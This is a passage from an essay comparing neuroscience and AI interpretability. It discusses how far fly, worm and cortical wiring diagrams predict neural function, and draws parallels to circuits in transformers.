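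Two copies of one person's emulation would have the same relationship, and labels from the first would apply to the second until different experiences made them diverge. Emulations of two different people would share cell types, but their pyramidal cells would have no known one-to-one correspondence. An interpreter who had found the cells that respond to a face in one emulation would know which cell type to look for in the other, but would have to show it faces to find which cells of that type respond.

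## Predicting function from a wiring diagram

Two neighbouring pyramidal cells of the same type can respond to different edges because they receive different inputs. An interpreter who knew every input might therefore predict what each cell responds to before recording from it. Neuroscientists have long disagreed about how well this would work. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a 2012 debate in which Sebastian Seung argued that a complete map of a brain's connections could reveal how it computes. J. Anthony Movshon replied that someone could know all the connections and still not understand how the brain turns electrical signals into thought and behaviour.

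The roundworm *C. elegans* was once the only animal with a complete connectome. The fruit fly has since become a better test case, because physiologists had already recorded from many cells in its visual system and could check others' predictions from the wiring.

### A fly's motion pathway with 734 unknown values

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. They knew which cells connect and through how many synapses, but not how quickly each cell responds or how strong a synapse is. In the model, the voltage $V_i$ of cell $i$, which belongs to type $t_i$, changes as follows:

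$$\tau_{t_i}\frac{dV_i}{dt} = -V_i + V^{\text{rest}}_{t_i} + e_i + \sum_j \alpha_{t_i t_j}\,\sigma_{t_i t_j}\,N_{ij}\, f(V_j)$$

This is close to the point neuron described earlier, but the model cells don't spike, because many cells near the fly's eye don't. The input $e_i$ comes from light and reaches only the photoreceptors. The function $f$ passes on positive voltages and turns negative ones into zero. $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from cell $j$ to cell $i$ in the connectome. The sign $\sigma$ is $+1$ for excitation and $-1$ for inhibition. The team took most signs from data on the genes that each cell type expresses, and guessed the transmitter for a few types.

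The remaining unknowns are a resting voltage $V^{\text{rest}}$ and a time constant $\tau$ for each cell type, and the strength $\alpha$ of a single synapse for each connected pair of types. One very large cell counts as two types because its parts act separately, which brings the number of types to 65. That makes 65 resting voltages, 65 time constants and 604 synapse strengths, or 734 values in all.

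Lappalainen and colleagues also calculated how many values they would have had to find if they had known less, assuming for simplicity that every type has 721 cells:

| What the modellers take as known | Values left to find |
|---|---|
| Only the number of cells | 2,196,421,955 |
| Cells of a type share values, and the wiring repeats across the eye | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no more than five columns sideways | 384,605 |
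| Only 604 pairs of types connect | about 55,000 |
| Synapse counts give the relative strengths within each pair | 734 |

The largest reduction in parameters, a factor of 721, comes from repetition. The fly's eye has the same small circuit behind each facet, in a unit called a column, so the modellers could copy one local wiring pattern across the whole field of view. Olah listed this kind of weight-tying among the advantages of engineered networks, but it also evolved, at least approximately, in the fly.

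To find the 734 values, the team needed to know what the pathway is for. They assumed that it estimates optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of the image is moving, and trained the model to do this on 23 sequences from a computer-animated film. A small second network translated the cells' activity into an estimate of motion. It received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the comparison between earlier and later images needed to detect motion had to happen inside the model of the fly.

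Because more than one set of values might do the task well, they trained 50 versions of the model and mostly analysed the ten that did it best. None of the training used recordings from a fly.

### How the predictions compared with recordings

The team compared the trained models with results from 26 earlier studies. In flies, some visual cells respond more strongly when the image gets brighter (ON cells) and others when it gets darker (OFF cells). Physiologists had already established the preference of 32 of the modelled cell types. The median prediction was correct for all 32, and the single best model was correct for 30.

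The models also identified the fly's best-known motion detectors, the T4 and T5 cells. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and each has four subtypes that prefer different directions. The models correctly predicted that the cells supplying T4 and T5 do not prefer any direction. Asymmetric wiring alone could not explain these predictions. The team estimated that 19 cell types receive the asymmetric input from several columns that a motion detector needs, but only 12 of them were selective for motion in the models.

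Because every part of the model corresponds to a part of the fly, the team could trace how a T4 cell detects direction. The subtype that prefers upward motion receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and slower inhibition from just above it. When a bright edge moves up, it reaches the excitatory inputs first, and the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. When the edge moves down, it triggers the inhibition first, so the inhibition coincides with the excitation and cancels much of it. Physiologists had found the same arrangement in living flies. The models also suggested that T4 cells with the same preference excite one another, a connection that research on these cells had largely neglected.

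The models also made errors. For example, the best group predicted that a cell type called Tm4 would respond to a flash of light in the opposite way from the real cell. The test also favoured the models, because motion detection is among the best-understood computations in the fly and the team used that knowledge to choose the training task. John Tuthill, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The Transmitter that most published models of this kind have predicted simple functions that people already understood from recordings.

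### Which knowledge the predictions depended on

The team repeated the exercise with parts of the prior knowledge removed. When they kept the full connectome but chose the 734 values at random, the models still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately, but predicted poorly which cells detect motion and in what direction. Whether light raises or lowers a cell's voltage depends largely on how many inhibitory steps lie between the eye and the cell, not on exact connection strengths. Detecting motion depends on timing, and random values produce the wrong timing.

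Models predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately only when they were given the signs of the connections (excitatory or inhibitory) instead of having to learn them. The team had taken most of the signs from gene expression, so part of the model's success came from genetics and not from the wiring.

Models given only the connections between cell types, and not those between individual cells, made poor predictions. Models given the cell-to-cell connections but not the synapse counts could predict which cells detect motion, but not the direction each responds to most strongly.

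Lappalainen and colleagues also tested how finely they had to divide the cells into types. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type and those of T5 into another did not make the models worse, presumably because the subtypes differ mainly in where their inputs come from, which the connectome still recorded. But when the team merged all the excitatory types into one, all the inhibitory types into another and the few mixed types into a third, the models did no better than those with random values. Much of the models' success therefore depended on the cell types, which grouped cells that could share a time constant and a synaptic strength. An interpreter with a connectome but no types would have had to guess far more of these values.

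### Why sparse wiring helps

A connectome and a task do not usually determine how a network works, because many settings of the connection strengths can produce the same behaviour. The team suspected that the fly was an easier case because its wiring is sparse. Each modelled cell has an average of about 33 inputs, fewer than one in a thousand of those possible. Each absent connection means one fewer strength to estimate and one fewer route that an explanation could include.

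Researchers tested this idea on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained 25 networks at each of several connection densities and treated each one as if it were a brain. For each, they trained a second network with the same wiring on the same task, leaving it to learn the remaining values, including the connection strengths. They then compared how matching neurons in the two networks responded to the same images. The median correlation was 0.85 when the networks had 10 percent of the possible connections, but only 0.38 at 80 percent. When the second network also received noisy estimates of the connection strengths, the median was above 0.9 at every density.

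The fly model lies between these two conditions, since synapse counts give the relative strengths of connections within a pair of cell types but not their absolute strengths. Human wiring is also extremely sparse, but this makes prediction look a little easier than it is, because the difficulty also depends on how many strengths are unknown. If cells of the same type could not share values, a human brain would have an enormous number of strengths to find, even with such sparse wiring.

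The wiring would be useful to interpreters of an emulation even though they would not need it to predict activity. If sparse connections and a known task leave few possible mechanisms, an interpreter who knows both has fewer explanations to test.

### Reading a circuit before anyone had recorded it

In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) tried to explain visual function from the wiring without training a model. He noted that physiologists had recorded visual responses from fewer than a fifth of the fly's 200 or more optic-lobe cell types. Nobody had recorded from the Dm3 cells, though anatomists had known of them since 1970 and had recently divided them into three types, each with dendrites pointing in a different direction.

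The main input to a Dm3 cell comes from Tm1 cells. There is one Tm1 cell for each facet of the eye, and earlier recordings had shown that it responds to darkening in roughly that facet's part of the image. Seung therefore used a simple estimate of a Dm3 cell's response:

$$R = \sum_h N_h\, I_h$$

where $N_h$ is the number of synapses from the Tm1 cell at position $h$ and $I_h$ is how active that cell is. A typical Dm3 cell receives strong input from three Tm1 cells in a straight line. Suppose each of them makes ten synapses. A dark bar lying along the line activates all three and gives a response of 30, while a bar across it activates one and gives 10. On this reasoning, Dm3 cells should prefer edges or bars at a particular angle.

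Seung mapped the inputs of 1,273 Dm3 cells and found that the typical map was about four times as long as it was wide. The maps of the three Dm3 types lined up with the three axes of the eye's hexagonal grid. Three types of TmY cells also had elongated inputs, roughly at right angles to those of the Dm3 types. Together the six types would cover all orientations in steps of about 30 degrees.

The connections between these cells fitted the same interpretation. Dm3 cells are probably inhibitory and mostly contact cells with a different preferred angle, which could sharpen each cell's selectivity. TmY cells are probably excitatory and mostly contact others of their own type. If part of a contour were faint or missing, cells that responded to the rest of it could help the cells covering that part to fire.

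Besides the connectome, Seung relied on recordings of Tm1. Without them, the maps would have shown a row of inputs but not what they carry. Theorists had also proposed both patterns of connection for the mammalian visual cortex more than 40 years earlier, so Seung knew what the patterns might be for. The researchers who tried to interpret the games chip lacked this kind of background theory.

Further along the pathway, the wiring is consistent with more than one function. A cell type called LC10e receives input from two TmY types that respond best to edges at different angles. If either input is enough to activate LC10e, it detects an edge at either angle, but if it needs both, it could detect corners. Suppose each active input contributes 1. The same connections then compute "or" with a threshold of 0.5 and "and" with a threshold of 1.5. Seung considered corner detection speculative for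 this reason, and because LC10e has other strong inputs whose effects are unclear.

He also acknowledged that a cell's field of view might be longer than predicted if excitation arriving through intermediate cells could activate it without direct input. Where excitatory and inhibitory routes overlapped, he often could not predict which would have the stronger effect.

*Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026) reports that recordings in living flies have since confirmed Seung's central prediction about Dm3 cells. Simulations in a Princeton student thesis, *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), support the proposed mechanism. In a model built from the connectome, all six cell types preferred particular orientations, about 30 degrees apart. The simulated Dm3 responses closely resembled another laboratory's recordings from flies shown the same moving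 stripes. Removing connections one kind at a time showed that the selectivity depended on both the shape of the inputs and inhibition. Competition among Dm3 cells also sharpened the TmY cells' responses by suppressing cells that would otherwise have inhibited them.

Liew, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, simulated spiking neurons with the wiring of the complete fly brain. When they presented oriented stimuli to the network, orderly maps of preferred orientation emerged. But the simulation starts from the same connectome that Seung used and is bound to share some of his assumptions, so the recordings are much stronger evidence that he was right.

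### Testing many cell types at once

Kyllmann and Keesey collect many other cases in which a connectome led to new findings. One team mapped the synapses onto the axons of the 1,314 cells that carry commands from the fly's brain to its nerve cord. The map suggested that eight neurons influence the cells that trigger escape. When the researchers activated those eight neurons with light, the escape cells became more excitable. In another case, a model built from the wiring predicted that feedback connections are critical for cells that respond to hue, and genetic experiments confirmed this.

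A collection of successes cannot show how often such predictions fail, since researchers choose which predictions to pursue and rarely write papers about the ones that come to nothing. Currier and Clandinin (2025) carried out a fairer test in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*. They recorded the visual responses of 43 cell types in the fly and compared them with predictions from the connectome. (The preprint of *Infrequent strong connections* gives the number as 91.)

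The predictions were accurate for some properties, including orientation tuning, but surprisingly poor for others, including the size of the receptive field, the part of the image a cell responds to. Currier (2025) reports in *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics*, a conference summary of the work, that the connectome also predicted preferences for colour and direction of motion.

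The prediction about size failed. It relied on the natural assumption that a cell whose branches cover a large area will respond to a large area. In Seung's maps, a Dm3 cell spreads over many columns but receives strong input from only about three, which suggests one reason the assumption could be wrong. The location of a cell's strong synapses is evidently a better guide to the area it responds to than the spread of its branches.

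Currier and Clandinin found that cells with a higher density of incoming synapses responded more strongly, and that pairs with stronger connections had more closely related activity. But they could not predict a cell's response well by adding up the activity of its inputs, weighted by connection strength, as many models do. A cell's strongest inputs resembled one another more than expected by chance, and together had a larger effect than their share of the synapses implied. This may help explain why Seung succeeded with a map of one dominant input. An interpreter might do better to focus on the few strongest connections than to weight every synapse equally.

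The conference summary also reports that cell types with similar responses tended to have similar wiring, but similar wiring did not reliably go with similar responses. The preprint concludes that physiology predicts wiring better than the reverse. The abstract of the published version omits this claim, which is a reason to treat it cautiously. If it is right, it would be hard to label an unrecorded cell by finding a recorded cell with similar connections. Clandinin told The Transmitter that simulations built from connectomes might provide a "sketch" of what a brain area does, without being reliable about individual cells.

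### The worm's missing signals

The fly's visual system is unusually orderly, and most of the cell types in Lappalainen's model appear once in each column. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a much smaller nervous system of 302 neurons, but researchers have been less able to predict its activity from its wiring.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the others in the worm's head. Their atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons. For each pair, it gives the direction, strength and timing of any effect, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, the team averaged the results from 113 genetically identical worms.

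Neurons with a direct synaptic connection were more likely to affect each other, and the chance fell as the number of synapses between them rose. But a model based on the anatomy did not reproduce the measured pattern of signals. Some neurons responded even though they had no synaptic connection to the neuron the researchers had activated.

Part of the explanation is that neurons also communicate by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift through the tissue and act on any cell with the right receptor. In a map published in 2023, worm neurons have, on average, more neuropeptide links than synaptic ones. Randi and colleagues identified pairs of neurons that seemed likely to communicate this way. In mutant worms that could not release neuropeptides normally, the responses in these pairs were weaker.

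The two maps also differ in their larger organisation. Leifer's group at Princeton, which made the atlas, later clustered the worm's neurons by their synapses and again by their measured effects on one another. The two sets of clusters did not match across most of the brain. The exception was the pharynx, a simple feeding organ whose neurons form a largely separate community. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which simulated the worm from its wiring, likewise found groups of neurons that differed meaningfully from the clusters in the atlas. An interpreter who divided the worm's connectome into modules and tried to name the function of each would therefore often group the wrong neurons together.

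### One circuit, several rhythms

A chemical signal can also change what the existing synapses do. The classic example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Physiologists have known its wiring for decades. The circuit produces a fast rhythm that pumps and filters food and a slower one that works a set of teeth inside the stomach. Neurons elsewhere in the animal release substances such as dopamine, serotonin and peptides onto the circuit. Depending on the mixture, the rhythms speed up, change shape, start or stop, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to the other.

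The connections stay the same throughout. In the notation used for the fly, a substance at level $m$ leaves the synapse counts $N_{ij}$ alone but changes the other quantities:

$$w_{ij}(m) = \alpha_{ij}(m)\,\sigma_{ij}\,N_{ij}, \qquad \tau_i = \tau_i(m)$$

Neuromodulation can alter neurons' ion channels so that a silent neuron begins to fire in bursts. A single wiring diagram therefore describes several possible circuits, and the chemical state determines which one is operating.

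Eve Marder, who has spent much of her career on this ganglion, and Cori Bargmann raised such problems in a 2013 commentary on what a connectome would need to be informative. Marder also told The Transmitter that fly connectomes still omit electrical synapses, which pass current directly between cells. Two cells may have both chemical and electrical synapses between them, so a diagram of only the chemical ones can miss many parallel routes. Another neuroscientist, Adriane Otopalik, objected that a connectome shows a brain at a single moment and leaves out "what makes a brain a brain", which to her is how experience changes the connections.

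All these objections apply more to a connectome than to an emulation. An emulation of a crab would have to include the chemical signals to reproduce the animal's behaviour, so an interpreter could raise the simulated dopamine, run the circuit again and see which neurons changed rhythm. The interpreter would still have to explain the circuit in each of its states. A transformer has no equivalent of this chemical state. The effects of some components, such as attention heads, depend on the context, but the prompt and the weights together determine everything it computes.

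### How recordings settle what the wiring leaves open

If wiring is not enough to predict function, researchers need to know how much neural activity they must also record. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* studies this with theory and simulations. A teacher network stands for the brain. A student network has the same connections but is not given the properties of the teacher's neurons and synapses. The student is trained to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then is tested on whether it predicts the activity of the rest.

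A tiny example shows why recordings help. Suppose an input $x$ reaches a middle neuron through a synapse of strength $a$, and the middle neuron drives the output through a synapse of strength $b$. For positive signals, the output is

$$y = a\,b\,x$$

The task determines only the product $ab$. If $ab$ must equal 6, $a$ could be 2 and $b$ 3, or $a$ could be 1 and $b$ 6. A student trained on the task may learn the wrong pair and so mispredict the middle neuron's activity, which is $ax$. One recording from that neuron determines $a$, and the known product then gives $b$.

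In larger networks, the student could predict unrecorded neurons much better than chance from a small number of recordings. The number of recordings it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns it combines), not on the number of neurons. The simulations included networks built from real fly connectomes, such as the circuit that tracks the fly's heading. Without the connectome, the same approach failed, because a student with different wiring could match the recorded neurons without matching the rest.

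The 50 fly models trained by Lappalainen and colleagues show the same thing in a case where the true answer is known. The team sorted the models by the activity of the T4 cells that should prefer upward motion and found three groups. These cells preferred upward motion in one group, downward motion in another, and no direction in the third. Task performance barely distinguished the correct mechanism from the reversed one, with an average error of 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group.

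In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two inhibitory inputs to T4, had swapped roles. Mi4, an ON cell in the living fly, had become an OFF cell, and Mi9, an OFF cell in the fly, had become an ON cell. A researcher who recorded only T4 and discarded the models with the wrong direction would therefore also be left with the correct roles for Mi4 and Mi9.

A similar approach has improved predictions from the worm's connectome. Leifer's group trained a new model on part of the signal atlas and tested it on the rest, allowing only connections that exist in the worm. The Transmitter reports that the model captured most of the responses, including many between neurons with no direct synapse, by using longer routes through other neurons. Models with scrambled or unconstrained wiring did badly.

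Signals in the worm may not follow those longer routes. A model with no other way to connect two neurons might learn a chain of synapses that imitates the effect of a neuropeptide. Still, the comparison with scrambled wiring is good evidence that the real diagram contains information about function, even though the earlier attempt to read function directly from it failed. A connectome seems most informative when researchers combine it with some activity data.

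This theory would be more useful to the builders of an emulation than to its interpreters, who could record every neuron. It implies that the builders might not have to measure the properties of every cell in a brain if they had the full wiring and well-chosen recordings. It also implies that an emulation tuned only to reproduce behaviour could do so through a mirror-image mechanism. A correct explanation of that emulation would then be wrong about the original brain.

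### Exact but crowded wiring in transformers

A transformer's wiring diagram has none of the gaps that trouble users of a connectome, but it is hard to interpret because nearly every possible connection exists. In a model whose residual stream has 10,000 dimensions, one MLP neuron reads from and writes to all of them, so it has 20,000 weights, almost none of which are zero. Seung could begin with three strong inputs in a row, but a transformer's neuron has no such obvious starting point.

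A component's connections can still help to identify what it does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, examined features from a cross-layer transcoder, which are the kind of unit that attribution graphs use. Two features both responded to text about the colour green and promoted words related to green. But when the researchers suppressed each feature in turn while asking a model the colour of grass, only one suppression changed the answer, from "Green" to "Red".

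The features' onward connections explained the difference. The feature that had no effect led mainly to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, while the other led to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The researchers used this to predict when the first feature would have an effect. When they asked the model for green's numerical code and suppressed that feature, the answer changed to the code for blue.

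The same approach worked only moderately well in a broader test. The researchers assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group affected the answer to a given prompt. They asked the language model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, with a score of 0 for putting the right one first and 1 for putting it last. Random guessing would average 0.5. Given examples of text that activates each feature, Opus scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature directly promotes improved the score only to 0.446, whereas adding the feature's onward connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three kinds of information, Opus scored 0.355.

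Goel and colleagues present this as preliminary work, and ten groups is a small sample. They also ranked the connections partly by how often the features are active together, as Ameisen and colleagues had done, so this is not a test of weights alone.

Engineers, unlike neuroscientists, can also train a network to have fewer connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The fly's motion pathway has a similar proportion of its possible connections, although the two figures are not strictly comparable.

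The team then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of components, that could do each of several simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. They removed as many components as possible by fixing the activity of each at its average. Among models that predicted text equally well, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones.

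Some circuits were small enough to read completely. In the circuit for quotation marks, one early neuron detects that a quotation has opened, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next. Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested by detecting opening brackets and averaging the result over the preceding text. Someone who knows this can predict that a long list will dilute the average and cause the model to get the depth wrong, and the researchers found that it did. Seung made the same sort of prediction about Dm3 cells, but the researchers could check theirs within minutes.

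Holding the other components at their averages is open to the doubts Geng and colleagues raised about such tests, and the team chose simple tasks. Gao and colleagues also estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They began connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that the readable circuits could help explain the dense one, but described those results as preliminary.

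## Layers, regions and the layout of a brain or a model

Anatomists knew where the parts of a brain were long before anyone could trace the connections between them, and location is still the first thing researchers learn about most cells. How well location predicts a cell's function varies greatly between structures. The strongest evidence that it can comes from a ring of tissue in the middle of a fly's brain, where a cell's position corresponds to a direction in the outside world.

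### The fly's compass

An animal turning in the dark has to keep track of which way it is facing. Decades ago, theorists proposed that rats do this with a circuit called a ring attractor. In the model, neurons are arranged in a circle, and each represents one heading. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits the others, so activity gathers into a single bump that sustains itself. The bump can rest anywhere on the circle, and its position represents the remembered heading. When the animal turns, a second group of cells moves the bump around the circle.

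*Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes a 2015 experiment in which Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman saw such a bump in a living fly. They fixed the fly's head in place and let it walk on a floating ball, while a surrounding screen moved in response to its steps. They imaged cells whose branches divide the doughnut-shaped ellipsoid body into 16 wedges. Five or six neighbouring wedges were active at a time, and the active patch moved round the ring as the fly turned. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists other signs that matched the theory. For example, the bump persisted when there was nothing to see, and it locked onto one of two competing landmarks when the fly saw both.

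The anatomy also suggested how the bump moves. Each compass cell sends a branch from its wedge to one side of a second structure, the protocerebral bridge, so the bump appears there twice, once on the left and once on the right. Shift cells carry the signal from the bridge back to the ring. Those from the left half of the bridge connect slightly clockwise of the original wedge, and those from the right half connect slightly counterclockwise. If a left turn excites the left-hand shift cells more strongly than the right-hand ones, they will excite the compass cells just clockwise of the bump, and the bump will move that way.

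Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues described this mechanism based on the shapes of the cells and then tested it in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* (2017). In ten flies, the difference in activity between the left and right shift cells followed the speed and direction of turning, with an average correlation of 0.65. Blocking the shift cells' output changed the activity of the compass cells, as the mechanism requires.

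A short calculation shows why the sideways offset works. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, model a ring of $N$ neurons, where neuron $j$ prefers heading $\theta_j$ and receives total input $h_j$:

$$\tau \frac{dh_j}{dt} = -h_j + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \big[J_I + J_E\cos(\theta_j-\theta_k) + v\sin(\theta_j-\theta_k)\big]\,\phi(h_k) + c$$

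Here $\phi$ passes on positive values and blocks negative ones, $J_I$ is the inhibition that every neuron receives, $J_E$ is the strength of local excitation, $v$ is the turning speed and $c$ is a constant. The sine term stands for the shift cells. If the bump is centred on $\psi$, the part of the sum that varies around the ring is proportional to

$$J_E\cos(\theta_j-\psi) + v\sin(\theta_j-\psi) = R\cos(\theta_j-\psi-\delta), \qquad \tan\delta = \frac{v}{J_E}$$

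where $R$ is a positive number. When the fly isn't turning, $\delta$ is zero, so the input is strongest at the centre of the bump and holds it in place. During a turn the strongest input falls slightly ahead of the bump, which keeps moving towards it.

The fly also mostly avoids a failure that theory predicted for ring attractors with few neurons, in which the bump slides into the nearest of a few favoured positions whenever the animal stops. The fly's ring has far fewer distinct headings than theorists thought a good compass needed. But when Noorman and colleagues imaged flies walking in darkness, the bump sometimes stayed in place for several seconds and showed no sign of drifting to particular positions. They then proved that even a tiny network can hold a bump at any angle if $J_E$ takes one of $N-3$ exact values. For six neurons, these values are 12, 4 and 2.4, and the bump drifts at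 other values, such as 6 or 3.

Because the compass is so small, it is sensitive to noise and tuning errors. If someone emulated a fly from its connectome and got the synaptic strengths slightly wrong, the copy's sense of heading might drift in a way that the living fly's does not. An interpreter could easily mistake this drift for a feature of the design.

### How much of the compass is in the layout

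Before there was a connectome, researchers guessed which cells of the central complex (the region that contains the compass) were connected by checking where their branches overlapped under a light microscope. In *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman (2018) tested 70 pairs of cell types by activating one and watching the other. The general flow of information was as expected, but they found fewer connections than the overlaps implied. Several neighbouring structures that anatomists had taken for possible outputs mostly supplied inputs.

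Hulse, Haberkern and colleagues (2021), in *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, later mapped the synapses of about 3,000 neurons in the region, though their method could not detect electrical synapses or links through neuropeptides. The compass cells do belong to a network that resembles the theorists' ring. But the pattern is not visible in the raw table of connections, as Shan and Litwin-Kumar (2025) point out in *Graph embeddings for identifying symmetries in Connectomes*, and sorting the neurons by cell type does not reveal it. Diagonal bands appear only when the neurons of each type are arranged by preferred heading, an order researchers had worked out from the cells' physical locations.

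Shan and Litwin-Kumar wanted to recover the order without using location. Their algorithm gives each neuron $i$ a point $Z_i$ in an abstract space and predicts the number of synapses between two neurons from the distance between their points:

$$\hat{W}_{ij} = A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|Z_i-Z_j\|^2}{C^2}\right) + B$$

The values of $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the two cell types. After the points were fitted to the connectome, a search for circular arrangements showed that the compass neurons lay close to a circle, in the right order. Without the cell types, the circle was not clear. The method also found traces of the map of the visual field in the connections of cells whose axons no longer run in any map-like order. So the fly's interpreters got the answer early and easily from location, but they could have got it from connections and cell types together.

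The compass does not need to be round either. In locusts and bees the equivalent cells form an arc, according to *Estimating orientation in natural scenes*, while mammals have head-direction cells in several separate regions. *The head direction circuit of two insect species* found that the fly and locust circuits both have the connections of a ring attractor, although small anatomical differences affect how well each follows fast turns and holds a steady heading. In *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits*, Mitchell and Webb (2026) derive five rules for the circuits that steer an insect towards a goal. The rules are loose enough that species could be wired differently and still steer in the same way.

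Even in the fly, an interpreter cannot tell from a cell's place in the ring which compass bearing it stands for, because the angle between the bump and a given landmark differs from fly to fly. Anatomy shows what quantity the cells represent and in what order, but a recording is needed to match each cell to a bearing.

### Six layers and one proposed circuit

Almost every area of the mammalian cerebral cortex has the same six layers, with modest variations, whether it deals with vision, touch or planning. This led neuroscientists to propose a canonical microcircuit, a basic computing unit that evolution repeated across the cortex. In the standard version, signals arrive in layer 4, in the middle, pass up to layers 2 and 3 near the surface, and then go down to layers 5 and 6. If the idea is right, an interpreter who understood one patch of cortex would understand a good deal about all the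 others, as with the reused weights of a convolutional network.

The best-known proposal about what the circuit computes is predictive coding. Each area predicts the activity of the area below it and receives back only the part that it failed to predict. In a simple linear version, let $x_l$ be the activity that represents the world at level $l$ and let $W_l$ turn the activity of the level above into a prediction:

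$$e_l = x_l - W_l\, x_{l+1}, \qquad \frac{dx_{l+1}}{dt} \propto W_l^T e_l - e_{l+1}$$

If an area predicts an activity of 5 in the area below it and the actual value is 7, an error of 2 is sent up. The higher area then changes its estimate to reduce that error, while the last term limits how far the estimate can move from the prediction of the next area up.

Theorists propose that pyramidal cells near the surface carry errors to higher areas, and that those in the deep layers carry predictions to lower areas. *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding* explains the anatomical reasoning. Connections to higher areas start mainly in the upper layers and end in layer 4, whereas connections to lower areas start mainly in the deep layers and end almost everywhere except layer 4.

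The equations of predictive coding fit the layers of the cortex well, but this is weak evidence for the theory because the theorists already knew the anatomy. *Is predictive coding theory articulated enough to be testable?* describes how André Bastos and colleagues first wrote down the equations and then matched their terms to the cells in each layer. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* notes that some researchers have proposed other matches. The equations also omit constraints on real cells, such as the fact that firing rates cannot be negative. *Cortical networks with multiple interneuron types generate oscillatory patterns during predictive coding* therefore assigns positive and negative errors to separate groups of cells and adds three kinds of inhibitory neuron to do the subtraction. Shipp (2016), in *Neural Elements for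 Predictive Coding*, contrasts the simple theory with a rich cortical circuitry that nobody has fully documented.

Some recordings support it. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues had mice run through a virtual corridor and occasionally froze the scene while the animals kept running. Some cells in the upper layers of the visual cortex fired strongly at this mismatch between movement and vision. Other evidence is more ambiguous. Neurons respond less to a repeated picture, which would happen if the brain had learned to expect it, but also if the neurons were fatigued. A decade after Shipp's review, *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* (2026) still calls the assignment of errors and predictions to layers a "plausible mapping".

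### A dispute about rhythms

If the cortex uses the same circuit everywhere, its layers might also show the same pattern of activity everywhere. Mendoza-Halliday, Major and colleagues (2024) reported such a pattern in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*. They lowered probes with up to 32 contacts through 14 areas of the cortex in five macaques and measured the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many nearby cells. Fast gamma rhythms, at 50 to 150 cycles per second, were strongest near the surface, while slower alpha and beta rhythms, at 10 to 30 cycles per second, were strongest in the deep layers. Plotted against depth, the two curves crossed at about layer 4, which the team confirmed in a few areas by marking the tissue and examining it afterwards. The pattern was very similar in marmosets and humans but less so in mice.

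There is disagreement about whether the pattern is ubiquitous. Judging by eye, researchers identified it in 61 percent of 810 probe recordings; two algorithms identified it in 64 and 81 percent. Mackey, Duecker and colleagues (2024), in *Is there a ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power*, found it in 61 to 64 percent of recordings from the auditory and visual cortex of other monkeys and called it "common but by no means universal". Major, Abdaltawab and colleagues (2025), in *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif across independent studies*, replied on behalf of the original team. They reanalysed the critics' data and found the pattern in 66 percent of recordings by eye and in 78 percent with an improved algorithm.

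The two sides hardly disagree about how often the pattern appears, but they do disagree about layer 4. Mackey and colleagues found that the crossing point identified layer 4 in only 29 to 33 percent of their recordings. They had located the layer by its electrical response to a stimulus, and Major and colleagues objected that this is less reliable than examining the tissue. The objection is reasonable, but the original team had examined tissue for only about two dozen probe positions. Their results from the first visual area were also untidy, with the slow rhythm peaking in the white matter beneath the cortex, probably because the probe was picking up signals from a neighboring area.

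The Transmitter's *Dispute erupts over universal cortical brain-wave claim* quotes one critic, Charles Schroeder, who thinks cortical activity "should produce diversity rather than uniformity". Aitor Morales-Gregorio, an outside researcher, told the same outlet that a pattern may exist but the 2024 conclusions were far too optimistic about how general it is.

Interpreters of an emulation could find layer 4 in the scan without using rhythms. The rhythm pattern would interest them more as a clue that the layers work in a similar way in different areas. But like the rhythms of the games chip, it would suggest where activity occurs, not what the parts compute.

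### Columns that may do nothing

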